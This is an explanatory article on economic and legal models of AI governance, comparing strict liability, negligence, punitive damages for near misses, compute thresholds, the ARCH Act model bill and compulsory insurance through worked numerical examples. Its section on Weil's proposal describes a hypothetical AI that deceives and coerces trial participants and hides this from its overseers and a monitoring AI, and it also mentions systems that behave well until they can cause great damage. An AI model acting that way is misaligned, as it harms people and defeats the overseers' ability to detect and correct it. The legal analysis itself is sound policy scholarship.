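# Economic models of AI governance: liability rules, compute thresholds and limits on speed

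## Harms that AI developers do not pay for, and the tools economists compare

Economic models of AI governance are simplified mathematical descriptions of how AI developers respond to rules and whether society gains or loses as a result. Economists and legal scholars use them to compare the tools governments could apply to developers: liability for harm, compulsory insurance, approval before release, duties that begin above a certain amount of training computation, taxes or caps on that computation, and limits on how fast competing laboratories may advance. Much of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, and several of the papers are preprints that no journal had reviewed when they appeared. The underlying theory comes from the economics of pollution, which goes back to Arthur Pigou's work of 1920, and the economics of accidents, which took its present form in the 1970s and 1980s.

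In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that a law works better the more precisely its drafters identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

Economists usually justify a law by pointing to an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity, and not by harm alone. Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT*, a December 2023 law review article, gives the example of a lawyer who copies a false answer from the chatbot into a court brief. The lawyer accepted the terms of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so the lawyer's own embarrassment is not an externality. The client's loss is an externality because the client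 never dealt with OpenAI.

Bargaining could in principle solve the problem. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School who developed much of this theory, gives an example in his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A firm's pollution does $1,000 of harm that a $100 smoke scrubber would prevent, so a victim who could negotiate easily would pay the firm to install one. The victims of a future AI-assisted cyberattack cannot make such an offer because they do not yet know who they are. Customers have a little more power than strangers. Shavell points out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that if diners knew each restaurant's risk of food poisoning, they would avoid the careless ones, and restaurants would take care even without the threat of a lawsuit. If diners know only the average risk, a careful restaurant cannot charge more for its care and loses this incentive.

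### One accident under two liability rules

An economist models a choice that a firm faces, such as how much to spend on safety, by writing down what the firm earns from each option. A rule, such as a duty to compensate victims, changes those earnings and perhaps the choice. The economist then uses a welfare measure, which adds up gains and losses, to compare the firm's choice with the social optimum, the choice that maximises total benefit minus total cost for everyone in the model. Shavell's 1980 article measures welfare as the benefits of the activity minus both accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. This measure ignores who wins and who loses, so a dollar that a bystander loses counts the same as a dollar that a firm earns. The article also assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that people are risk neutral, meaning that they care about a risk only through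 its expected harm, which is the probability of the harm times its size.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model that could cause an accident costing strangers $10bn. The developer can spend nothing, $20m or $100m on safety, and the more it spends, the less likely the accident is. These numbers are invented to show how the rules differ. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, which in this example means spending less than $100m on safety.

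| Spending on safety | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $500m | $500m | $500m | $500m |
| $20m | 2% | $200m | $220m | $220m | $220m |
| $100m | 0.5% | $50m | $150m | $150m | $100m |

The first $20m removes $300m of expected harm, and the next $80m removes another $150m. Spending $100m is therefore the social optimum among the three options, even though it leaves a 1 in 200 chance of a $10bn accident. If a further $60m could cut the chance to 0.1%, it would remove only $40m of expected harm, so it would be wasteful under this model.

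With no liability rule, the developer bears only its own spending on care, so it spends nothing. Under strict liability, its costs equal society's in every row, so it spends $100m. Under negligence it also spends $100m, because that is the least it can spend to avoid liability. More generally, let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm. Society wants the x that minimises x + p(x)h, and a strictly liable firm minimises the same sum. Under negligence, a firm compares that sum, for any x below the legal standard, with the cost of meeting the standard. Shavell credits J. P. Brown with the first proof, in 1973, that both rules produce optimal care.

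Strict liability and negligence can lead to different decisions about whether to release a model. Suppose the model would bring in $120m of profit before safety costs. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $150m in safety spending and damages, so it doesn't release the model. Under negligence, it spends $100m on safety, owes no damages, and releases the model for a $20m gain. Third parties bear $50m of expected harm, so society loses $30m overall. The same thing happens for any model whose profit before safety costs is between $100m and $150m. Above $150m, the developer releases the model under either rule, and the rules differ only in who bears the $50m.

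Shavell's 1980 article distinguished care from the level of activity. If z is how often a firm engages in the activity and b(z) its benefit, society should expand the activity until the benefit of one more unit equals x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that meets the negligence standard expands until that benefit equals x alone. Similarly, drivers who obey every traffic rule still take trips of little value, because they do not pay for accidents that happen despite careful driving. For AI, z could be the number of releases or users.

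This argument for strict liability tacitly assumes that the developer's profit is the whole benefit of the release. If users gained $50m beyond what they paid, society would gain $20m overall, but strict liability would still block the release because the developer would pay for the external harm without collecting the external benefit. A negligence rule would happen to allow the release, which is the right outcome in this case.

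The rules also differ in what a court needs to know. Under strict liability, a judge needs to measure the $10bn of harm and establish who caused it. Under negligence, the judge also needs most of the table: what each level of care costs, how much it lowers the risk, and what the developer actually spent. A court that mistakenly set the standard at $20m would get $20m of care and a total expected cost of $220m. A court that set it at $140m would get $140m of care, even if the extra $40m bought no safety, because the developer's alternative costs $150m. The standard also cannot include care that a court cannot observe. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), an encyclopaedia entry with the same title as the survey, gives research and development as an example, which matters for AI because much of the industry's safety effort is research.

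Strict liability gives victims who could help prevent accidents little reason to be careful, because they are fully compensated. Courts usually address this by denying damages to careless victims, but careful victims are still compensated and so expose themselves to the risk too often. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right levels of care and activity. *Liability for Robots* (2021) extends his accident model to machines that make their own decisions. It proposes that operators and victims bear the cost of their own negligence, and that the manufacturer pay when neither was negligent, so that the manufacturer has a reason to keep improving the design.

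In practice, negligence is the dominant rule, and strict liability mainly covers especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Strict liability for AI developers would be an exception that lawmakers or courts would have to justify.

### Liability or safety regulation

A government can also require safety directly, for example by ordering every developer to spend the $100m or to pass a test that costs about as much. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations for choosing between the two approaches.

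One factor on Shavell's list is who knows more about the risk. Where firms understand the danger and the available precautions better than officials do, liability lets them use that knowledge, whereas a poorly informed regulator may order the wrong precautions. Sarel, who applied the list to ChatGPT, thinks AI creators are better informed than regulators because the technology changes faster than regulators can follow and because creators know what a fix would cost in their own code.

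When the harm is large, developers' limited ability to pay supports the opposite conclusion. A developer worth $1bn loses at most $1bn in the $10bn accident, so it will choose its safety spending as if the accident would do only $1bn of harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

Liability also gives firms a weaker incentive to prevent harm when victims may not sue. Each victim may lose too little to bother, the harm may take years to appear, or nobody may be able to show which firm caused it. AI adds a further difficulty, according to Sarel, because a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time a case reaches court, making evidence about the earlier version hard to recover. In theory, courts could correct for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only one harm in four led to payment, damages of four times the harm would restore the incentive, though in the example that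 would mean $40bn.

Liability usually costs less to administer than licensing, because legal costs arise only after something goes wrong. If 0.5% of releases caused accidents, courts would handle about one release in 200, while a licensing office would have to examine all 200. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's encyclopaedia entry cites estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives.

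Sarel concludes that three of the four considerations tend to favour liability for ChatGPT, the exception being the risk of escaping suit. That count depends heavily on the kind of harm. Sarel's running example is a misled lawyer whose client loses a moderate sum, and Sarel accepts that ability to pay favours liability only if the creators have enough money. With a $10bn accident and a small developer, the considerations would split closer to two against two. They also have no common unit, so counting them does little to show which matters most. Shavell's reading of existing law was that liability suits ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation, which is roughly how legal systems already divide them.

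Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that combining liability with safety regulation is generally better than using either alone, since the regulator lacks perfect information and liability deters less when firms escape suit or cannot pay. A safety standard sets a minimum for firms that liability would not deter, and the threat of damages pushes others to exceed it. Sarel is more doubtful about the combination, because a regulator may become less vigilant if it expects the courts to act, and a firm has reason to do only the minimum if compliance with the standard shields it from liability.

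An order to spend $100m on care has the same defect as a negligence rule, because the developer with $120m of profit complies and releases the model. To stop that release, the regulator would need to compare the model's benefits with its remaining risk.

### A price or a limit

A Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others, makes a firm face the full cost of its decision but leaves the decision to the firm. In the example, the developer would pay $500m, $200m or $50m at release, depending on its safety spending, whether or not the accident happened. It would then choose the same care as under strict liability and hold back the same model. It would also owe $50m for certain instead of risking a $10bn bill that it might be unable to pay. But the tax requires more information, because the tax office must estimate the probabilities in advance, while a court applying strict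 liability only has to measure harm that has already occurred.

The alternative to a tax is a quantity limit, such as a cap on pollution or on computing power. If the government knew every cost and benefit, it could get the same result with either one. Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* analyzes what happens when the government must set a tax or a cap before it knows what compliance will cost, and cannot change it for some time. The tax fixes the cost of the last unit of compliance but lets the amount of harmful activity vary, while the cap fixes the amount and lets that cost vary.

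*Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman 2018) restates the rule for choosing between a price on an activity and a limit on its quantity. A price is better when the marginal benefit of cutting the activity (the benefit of one more unit of reduction) is flatter than the marginal cost, and a quantity limit is better when the marginal benefit is steeper. For straight-line curves, the expected advantage of the price over the quantity limit is σ²(c − b)/(2c²), where c is the slope at which marginal cost rises, b is the slope at which marginal benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the unknown shift in costs. More uncertainty about costs increases the expected loss from choosing the wrong instrument, but it never changes which instrument is better.

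Weitzman's 1974 paper illustrates the case for quantities with a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. If the organisers offer a payment per flight, they may get too few planes, which would be disastrous, or too many, which would be useless, so they should order the number they need. A tax does better for carbon dioxide, because the damage comes from the total stock in the atmosphere. A few years of emissions barely change that stock, so the marginal benefit of cuts in any one period is nearly flat. For AI, the choice depends on whether expected harm rises gradually as developers use more computation or jumps beyond some level, and nobody has measured that curve. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) extends his rule for choosing between prices and quantities to several governments acting strategically, and concludes that each should apply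 it using its own slopes, provided that their uncertainties are independent.

Shavell disputes how much Weitzman's result proves, pointing out in his 2005 survey that it assumes a single tax rate. If the rate can rise with the amount of harm, taxes beat quantity limits, and he thinks such a schedule would usually be easy to implement. Weitzman had deliberately left such schedules out because he considered them too complicated to draw up, explain and keep current, and he accepted that mixed instruments can do better than a pure price or a pure quantity. They disagree more about administration than theory. A tax authority that could estimate how harm rises with each further unit of computation could use Shavell's schedule. Without that estimate, it would have to choose between a single tax rate and a fixed limit.

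### When each tool acts

Taxes and caps on training computation, duties that depend on how much is used, and limits on laboratories' speed apply before or during development. Tests, approval and compulsory insurance usually apply before release. Liability applies after harm, but it is meant to change earlier decisions. In the example, the strictly liable developer spent $100m, or withheld the model, before any accident happened. This works only if the developer expects to be solvent, identifiable and within reach of a court when damages are due.

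Governments know least about a model before it is trained, when they can see how much computing power the developer plans to use but can hardly tell what the model will do. One of Curl and Rozenshtein's design factors is that interventions are blunter further upstream, towards chip makers and cloud providers. A cap on computing power strict enough to prevent the dangerous model in the example would also prevent a harmless one that needed the same amount of computation. A good test before release can tell the two apart, but it does nothing about accidents during training or the developer's internal use.

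## Liability when the worst harm exceeds what a developer can pay

In the $10bn example, strict liability led the developer to spend $100m on safety, but only because it could pay for the whole accident. A judgment-proof developer, meaning one that can't pay the full damages, may spend less, and how much less depends on what it owns.

### How assets change the choice of care

When a strictly liable developer's assets A are smaller than the harm h, the developer chooses the safety spending x that minimises x + p(x)A, where p(x) is the probability of the harm. Its choice therefore does not depend on h.

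If it spends nothing, it expects to lose 5% of A. If it spends $20m, it expects to lose $20m plus 2% of A, which is cheaper only if 3% of A is more than $20m. A developer with less than about $0.67bn therefore spends nothing on safety. Going from $20m to $100m costs another $80m and lowers the chance of ruin by 1.5 percentage points, so it pays only for a developer with more than about $5.3bn. (Safety spending also reduces the assets at stake, which moves both cut-offs slightly.)

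The second cut-off is lower under negligence, because a developer that meets the $100m standard owes nothing if the accident still happens. A strictly liable developer that spends the same amount still has a 0.5% chance of losing everything. Under negligence, a developer with more than $4bn will therefore spend the $100m.

| Developer's assets | Safety spending under strict liability | Safety spending under negligence |
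|---|---|---|
| Under $0.67bn | $0 | $0 |
| $0.67bn to $4bn | $20m | $20m |
| $4bn to $5.3bn | $20m | $100m |
| Over $5.3bn | $100m | $100m |

The social optimum is $100m in every row. The advantage of negligence in the third row depends on the court setting the standard correctly and being able to check whether the developer met it.

Limited assets also distort the decision to release. Suppose a developer with $1bn could earn $120m from the model before safety costs. It would spend $20m on safety, expect to lose another $20m in damages, and release the model for an expected gain of $80m. The total expected cost to society at that level of care is $220m, so the release leaves society $100m worse off on average. A developer able to pay $10bn would withhold the model.

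Because h drops out, a developer that cannot pay for a $10bn accident takes no more care when the accident could cost $1tn. The further $60m of safety work that would cut the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.1% is wasteful if the harm is $10bn. If the harm is $1tn, the same work would remove $4bn of expected harm, but a developer with less than $15bn would still refuse to pay for it.

### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

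Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro Law, wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, while damages can still be collected. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) combines strict liability for ordinary harm with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. The punitive damages would apply to near misses, meaning accidents that are small enough for the developer to pay for but show that a much larger one was possible.

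Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10m in compensation. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2bn, so each participant would receive $20m in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

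This example charges the whole $2bn to one lawsuit, which is right only if such a lawsuit was certain to follow the deployment. More generally, Weil told Filan in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that courts should spread the expected harm from uncollectable risks across the cases in which they can collect. If the catastrophe has probability p and harm h, and a near miss has probability q, the extra award per near miss should be ph/q.

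Suppose the developer in the $10bn example could also cause near misses that do $100m of harm and are eight times as likely as the catastrophe at every level of safety spending, and that nobody collects anything after the catastrophe. The extra award is then one eighth of $10bn, or $1.25bn. The last row of the table shows a different kind of safety work, discussed below.

| Safety spending | Chance of near miss | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost, compensation only | Developer's expected cost, extra $1.25bn per near miss |
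|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 5% | $540m | $40m | $540m |
| $20m | 16% | 2% | $236m | $36m | $236m |
| $100m | 4% | 0.5% | $154m | $104m | $154m |
| $30m, cosmetic | 4% | 5% | $534m | $34m | $84m |

If we ignore the last row, a developer that pays only compensation for near misses spends $20m on safety. With the extra award, each near miss costs it $1.35bn, and its expected cost equals society's in the first three rows. A developer with $2bn can pay that award, so it spends $100m on safety.

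Without the division by q, the court would charge only the expected harm at the time of release ($500m, $200m or $50m, depending on care). The developer's total expected cost would then be $240m, $68m or $106m, so it would spend only $20m on safety.

Weil's rule also gives much poorer developers a reason to take care. A developer that would lose everything in a near miss would still spend $100m on care if it had more than about $0.67bn. Under ordinary strict liability, it would need more than $5.3bn. The threshold is lower because the near miss is eight times as likely as the catastrophe. But a developer with less than $1.35bn could not pay the full award, so it might still release models that it should withhold.

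Someone has to decide how large a harm must be before the damages count as uncollectible. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10bn, although his own law review article used $1tn as the limit. He would start with a low limit and raise it for developers who prove they can cover more. If a developer could buy a $100bn policy, for example, its punitive damages would reflect only the risk of harm above $100bn.

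### When near misses are rare or easy to suppress

Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely. The less likely they are, the larger each award has to be, and eventually it exceeds what the developer owns. In the example, even if a developer with $2bn lost everything in each near miss, it would choose to spend $100m on care only if near misses were at least 2.7 times as likely as the catastrophe.

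Weil also concedes that the cheapest way to prevent near misses may do little about the catastrophe. In the last row of the table, the developer spends $30m on cosmetic work that cuts the chance of a near miss to 4% but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 5%. In the clinical trial, this might be a filter that stops the system from sending coercive messages to patients without changing its tendency to deceive its overseers. The developer's expected cost is $30m plus 4% of $1.35bn, or $84m, compared with $154m for real safety work. It therefore picks the cosmetic work, and society's expected cost is $534m, almost as much as if the developer had done nothing.

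A better-informed court could not fully fix this problem. If it knew about the cosmetic work, it would calculate that the catastrophe was now 1.25 times as likely as a near miss and set the extra award at $12.5bn. But the developer has only $2bn to lose, so its expected cost would be $110m, and it would still prefer the cosmetic work. Only a developer with more than about $3.1bn to lose would choose differently.

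Weil told Filan that the size of the punitive damages should depend on how much costly measures to prevent the accident in question would also reduce the uncollectable risk. In the cosmetic case that link is weak, so the extra award would be small or zero. This is only a partial answer, because it removes the large reward for hiding symptoms but also the only charge for the catastrophe. With no extra award, the developer would still do the cosmetic work, which has an expected cost of $34m, compared with $36m if the developer spent $20m on real care.

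Weil sees no strong reason to think that either failure is likely. His proposal depends mostly on this judgment, which is about systems nobody has yet built. A system that misbehaves whenever it gets the chance would probably cause many small accidents first, as his clinical trial system did, but one that behaves well until it can do great damage would not.

### Charging more than the harm for ordinary losses

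Economists have reached a similar conclusion in a different way. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) models products that share control between AI and a human user, such as self-driving vehicles. Both can make mistakes that harm third parties, and the AI may also create a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. The producer chooses how much autonomy to give the AI and how much to spend on research that makes it safer.

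Chen and Hua find that making the producer pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses caused by the AI can reduce excessive autonomy and raise welfare, even when it discourages research. A well-designed liability rule can produce the efficient amount of both research and autonomy when the research is "balanced" and reduces the AI's general risk, but no liability rule achieves full efficiency when the research targets the extreme risk. In the abstract of the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, they add that regulations limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability.

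Suppose, with invented numbers, that every million miles driven by a carmaker's software causes $100,000 of expected harm to third parties in ordinary accidents. It causes another $50,000 of expected harm from the chance that the whole fleet fails at once, for which no court could collect damages. If the carmaker pays only for ordinary accidents, it pays a third less than the total expected harm, so autonomy looks cheaper than it is. If courts charge 1.5 times the harm in ordinary accidents, the carmaker pays the full $150,000 and chooses the right amount of autonomy.

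If research halves both risks, society and the carmaker each save $75,000 per million miles, so the carmaker has the right incentive to do the research. If the research halves only the risk of a fleet-wide failure, society saves $25,000 and the carmaker saves nothing, because the number of ordinary accidents has not changed. Raising the multiplier does not help. A court could lower the multiplier to 1.25 for carmakers that had done the research, but it would then have to judge the quality of safety research, much as a regulator would. Shavell named research as the kind of care that courts find hard to observe.

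The same reasoning explains why the best liability for AI and for human users differs even when the losses are identical, a result that Hua presented at a seminar (*Product Safety in the Age of AI*, 2024). In the carmaker example, a human driver who causes a $100,000 loss should pay $100,000, but a carmaker whose software causes the same loss should pay $150,000, because the software could also have failed across the whole fleet.

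Chen and Hua's rule is easier for a court to apply than Weil's, because it covers ordinary losses in general and the court doesn't have to decide whether a particular accident was a near miss. Both rules use accidents that developers can pay for as a stand-in for one they cannot, and neither encourages safety work that affects only the catastrophe. This matters for AI because research on preventing deception or loss of control might well be of that kind.

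### Whether courts could award the damages

US courts award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, and Weil expects plaintiffs to be unable to prove either in most cases of AI harm. Courts also interpret the due process clause of the US Constitution as limiting the size of punitive damages relative to compensation. Weil notes that some precedents allow high multiples, but the extra award is 12.5 times the compensation in the $10bn example and 200 times in his clinical trial example.

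His reply is that punitive damages exist partly because compensation alone deters too little, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. This answers the malice objection better than the constitutional one. A state legislature can change its own damages law but cannot override a constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, so the proposal needs judges to accept that the risk of harm too large to collect damages for justifies the ratio it requires.

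Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil points out that any safety rule rests on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. He told Filan that juries do not have to be accurate as long as they do not err systematically in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

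That argument is weaker when the developer has limited assets. Suppose half of all juries award $0.1bn for a near miss and the other half award $2.6bn. The average is $1.35bn, the correct total in the $10bn example. A developer with $2bn can pay only $2bn of the larger award, so it expects to pay $1.05bn on average. Unbiased jury errors therefore lead to too little deterrence, and the shortfall grows as awards become more erratic.

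### Strict liability or negligence for frontier models

Lawyers also dispute the strict liability half of Weil's proposal. His 2024 article replied to an essay in which Ketan Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law (the law for suing over harm outside a contract) should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI directly. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, develops the legal side of that view. It defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for suing the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

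One of Ramakrishnan's reasons is that negligence is more sensitive to the benefits a risky activity brings to people other than the developer. In the earlier example, strict liability blocked a worthwhile release that would have given users $50m more than they paid for it. Weil would reward such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes. In his view, excusing developers from the harm they cause is a badly targeted subsidy, because it rewards risky releases whether or not they benefit anyone else. His answer is right in principle, but it requires a government that can recognise the benefits and is willing to pay for them.

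They also disagree about what a victim should have to prove. Weil prefers strict liability partly because it gives courts less to determine. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence and add a malfunction doctrine, adapted from product liability. If a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. For instance, someone whose savings were stolen by an AI agent would not need to identify the mistake in the model's training. Ramakrishnan would also extend the developer's duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model acts much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

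These changes would remove much of the practical difference between the two rules for the most alarming kinds of misbehaviour, but the rules would still create different incentives for research. A negligence standard, as Weil describes it, requires only established safety practices, while a strictly liable developer gains from any new method that lowers its expected damages. This is probably his best argument against negligence, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe.

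Ramakrishnan's strongest point, which applies to both rules, is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society relies heavily on developers to discover them. Weil's punitive damages could make this worse. These would depend on how likely a catastrophe seemed at deployment, so a developer's own alarming test results would be the best evidence against it. But a developer that looks for risks can also fix them and pay less, and which effect would be larger is an empirical question. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be combined with prior regulation, in which government bodies or neutral experts check that developers are properly investigating and reducing the risks. Weil accepts a role for other tools but keeps liability as the main one.

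Other scholars would draw the line between the two rules differently. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue supports strict liability for physical harm from AI, but only where the remaining risk is insurable and consists of unrelated accidents. Almost by definition, a catastrophe does not meet that condition. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu argues that labelling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety was worth.

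Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, worries about a "perfection tax" on safety measures. If the law treated every guardrail failure as a product defect, adding a guardrail would expose developers to liability. Geistfeld would ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning. That test suits customers better than bystanders, who receive no warning.

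Advocates of strict liability often compare frontier AI with blasting, which courts treat as abnormally dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because everyone agrees that dynamite is dangerous, and it has injured people many times, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. But disagreement about the size of a risk is also a reason to prefer a rule under which the developer pays only if harm occurs. If the risk turns out to be tiny, strict liability for catastrophes costs the developer very little. A compromise would keep negligence but require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

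None of these variants changes how much a developer can pay. Reversing the burden of proof makes it easier to win a judgment, but recovery is still limited to the developer's assets.

### Contracts in place of lawsuits

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would rely much less on lawsuits of either kind. In his sketch, AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, with terms that reflect the risk. A florist might get generous coverage from the developer, and a hospital much less. The contracts could include compensation for third parties, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. Joining the system would shield developers from tort claims.

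A commenter on Ball's essay objected that this misses the central case, in which a developer injures someone it has no contract with. What a bystander would accept in a contract depends on what they could otherwise win in court, so tort law has to settle that first. The objection is sound for accidents to strangers. The promise to compensate third parties helps only if someone who represents them, such as a legislature, sets its terms.

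Ball says that the system probably does not cover catastrophic risks. He also doubts that liability does much about them, because managers tend to ignore losses of that size instead of investing to prevent them. For those risks he suggests collective insurance, like the scheme for nuclear power, or technical standards written narrowly for catastrophes. Weil's near-miss damages partly answer this doubt, because they turn a remote, unpayable loss into more frequent bills of a size that managers are used to planning for. For managers who believe that near misses will not happen either, Weil would add compulsory insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also has to accept the risk.

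### A model bill for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has drafted a strict liability law for AI catastrophes that any US state could adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, and could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

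The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, a figure in square brackets that each state could change. Catastrophic harm means at least one of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1bn of property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries may come from a single event or accumulate over twelve months across one developer's models.

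If several frontier developers contributed to a model, each would be liable for the whole harm and could then recover a share from the others. Companies that release a model's weights (the trained numbers that let anyone run it) would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any model derived from them. Most businesses that only use or resell a frontier model would be exempt from the Act, and developers could not pass the liability on to them by contract. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) instead treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

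The ARCH Act settles the dispute over proof in favour of strict liability, but it does little about developers that cannot pay. It has no clause on punitive damages and does not require insurance. Under the bill, a developer with $2bn facing the $10bn accident would still spend $20m on care. Liability does extend to a company that exercises day-to-day managerial control over the developer's AI work, so a wealthy parent that runs the developer's laboratory would also be liable, but passive investors would not.

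The thresholds also limit strict liability to the largest harms, whereas Weil's proposal focuses on near misses. A near miss that did $100m of property damage would not trigger strict liability unless it also killed or injured enough people, disrupted infrastructure or formed part of a yearly total that reached $1bn. Otherwise, its victims would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in force. The bill therefore makes it easier to win a case after a catastrophe, when the developer may have no money left, but changes nothing for most of the smaller accidents that developers could pay for.

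A state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties, but these are capped at $5m per violation unless the case involves critical infrastructure. The attorney general could ask for an injunction too, and a court order to stop deploying a model binds a developer regardless of its wealth. The drafters do not specify whether a court could grant an injunction before a catastrophe.

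## Insurance and shared liability for AI catastrophes

Under a strict liability law like the ARCH Act, victims can recover only what a developer owns. A government could also require developers to buy insurance, which would make victims more likely to be compensated by adding an insurer's money to the developer's. The effect on safety is less certain because of moral hazard, which means that a company has less reason to prevent an accident when someone else will pay for it.

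### When insurance makes a developer more careful

Suppose a developer with $2bn could cause the $10bn accident, and the law makes it insure the full $10bn with a company that breaks even on average. If the insurer can observe safety spending, it charges the expected harm at the developer's level of spending: $500m, $200m or $50m. If it can't, it has to charge the same price whatever the developer spends.

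| Safety spending | Developer's expected cost, no insurance | Developer's expected cost, premium follows care | Developer's expected cost, flat $500m premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100m | $500m | $500m |
| $20m | $60m | $220m | $520m |
| $100m | $110m | $150m | $600m |

Without insurance, the developer spends $20m on safety. When its premium depends on its safety spending, it spends $100m, the same as a developer that could pay for the accident. It also withholds the model that would earn $120m, because safety and insurance together cost $150m.

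With the flat premium, the developer spends nothing on care. The chance of an accident rises from 2% to 5%, so badly priced insurance is more dangerous than no insurance, although the victims would at least receive compensation. The insurer cannot fix this by charging less. If it charged $200m in the hope that the developer would spend $20m on care, the developer would still spend nothing and the insurer would lose $300m on average. The $500m premium does prevent any release that would earn less than that, but it stops careful and careless developers alike.

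A large deductible limits how much insurance weakens the incentive to spend on safety. Weil proposes that insurance pay only after the developer's own assets are gone. If the developer loses its $2bn first and pays a flat premium to cover the other $8bn, it spends $20m on safety, the same as it would without insurance.

Real insurers would probably see some kinds of care and miss others. An insurer might confirm that a developer follows standard testing practices but be unable to judge its safety research. If the premium fell to $200m after the first $20m of spending and no further, the developer would stop at $20m. Insurers can also make cover conditional on particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. An insurer that required the $100m of safety work could charge a single price and still get the right level of care, but it would have to know which work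 was worth requiring.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews evidence from other industries that mostly fits this pattern. In one US study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer. Insurance against rare, severe pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to make firms more careful. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has a weak effect at best and sometimes makes firms less careful. Insurers can also reduce their own bills without preventing any harm, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help clients bury damaging information. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents. The company did not fund the research.)

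### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of compulsory AI insurance often point to nuclear power. When the US government first opened the industry to private companies, utilities largely stayed out because they could not buy affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which directed liability to reactor operators, required them to carry insurance, and limited what they could owe.

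The Act covers accident losses in layers. The operator's own policy pays first. It comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies with a government-approved monopoly on this coverage. If the losses exceed that policy, the operators of all US reactors share the excess through premiums they pay only after the accident, a layer Congress added in 1975. The government originally promised to cover losses above the private insurance, but Congress phased out that promise as the industry took on more of the risk.

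The limit on liability works as a subsidy, because operators do not pay for expected harm above it. The subsidy's value depends on how often serious accidents happen, and estimates of that rate vary widely. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected one accident with core damage in every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's Rasmussen Report of 1975 had put the rate at one in 20,000. If each such accident left an average of $100m unpaid (an invented figure), the subsidy would be $250,000 a year per reactor at the insurers' rate and $5,000 at the government's. According to Trout, later accident records showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

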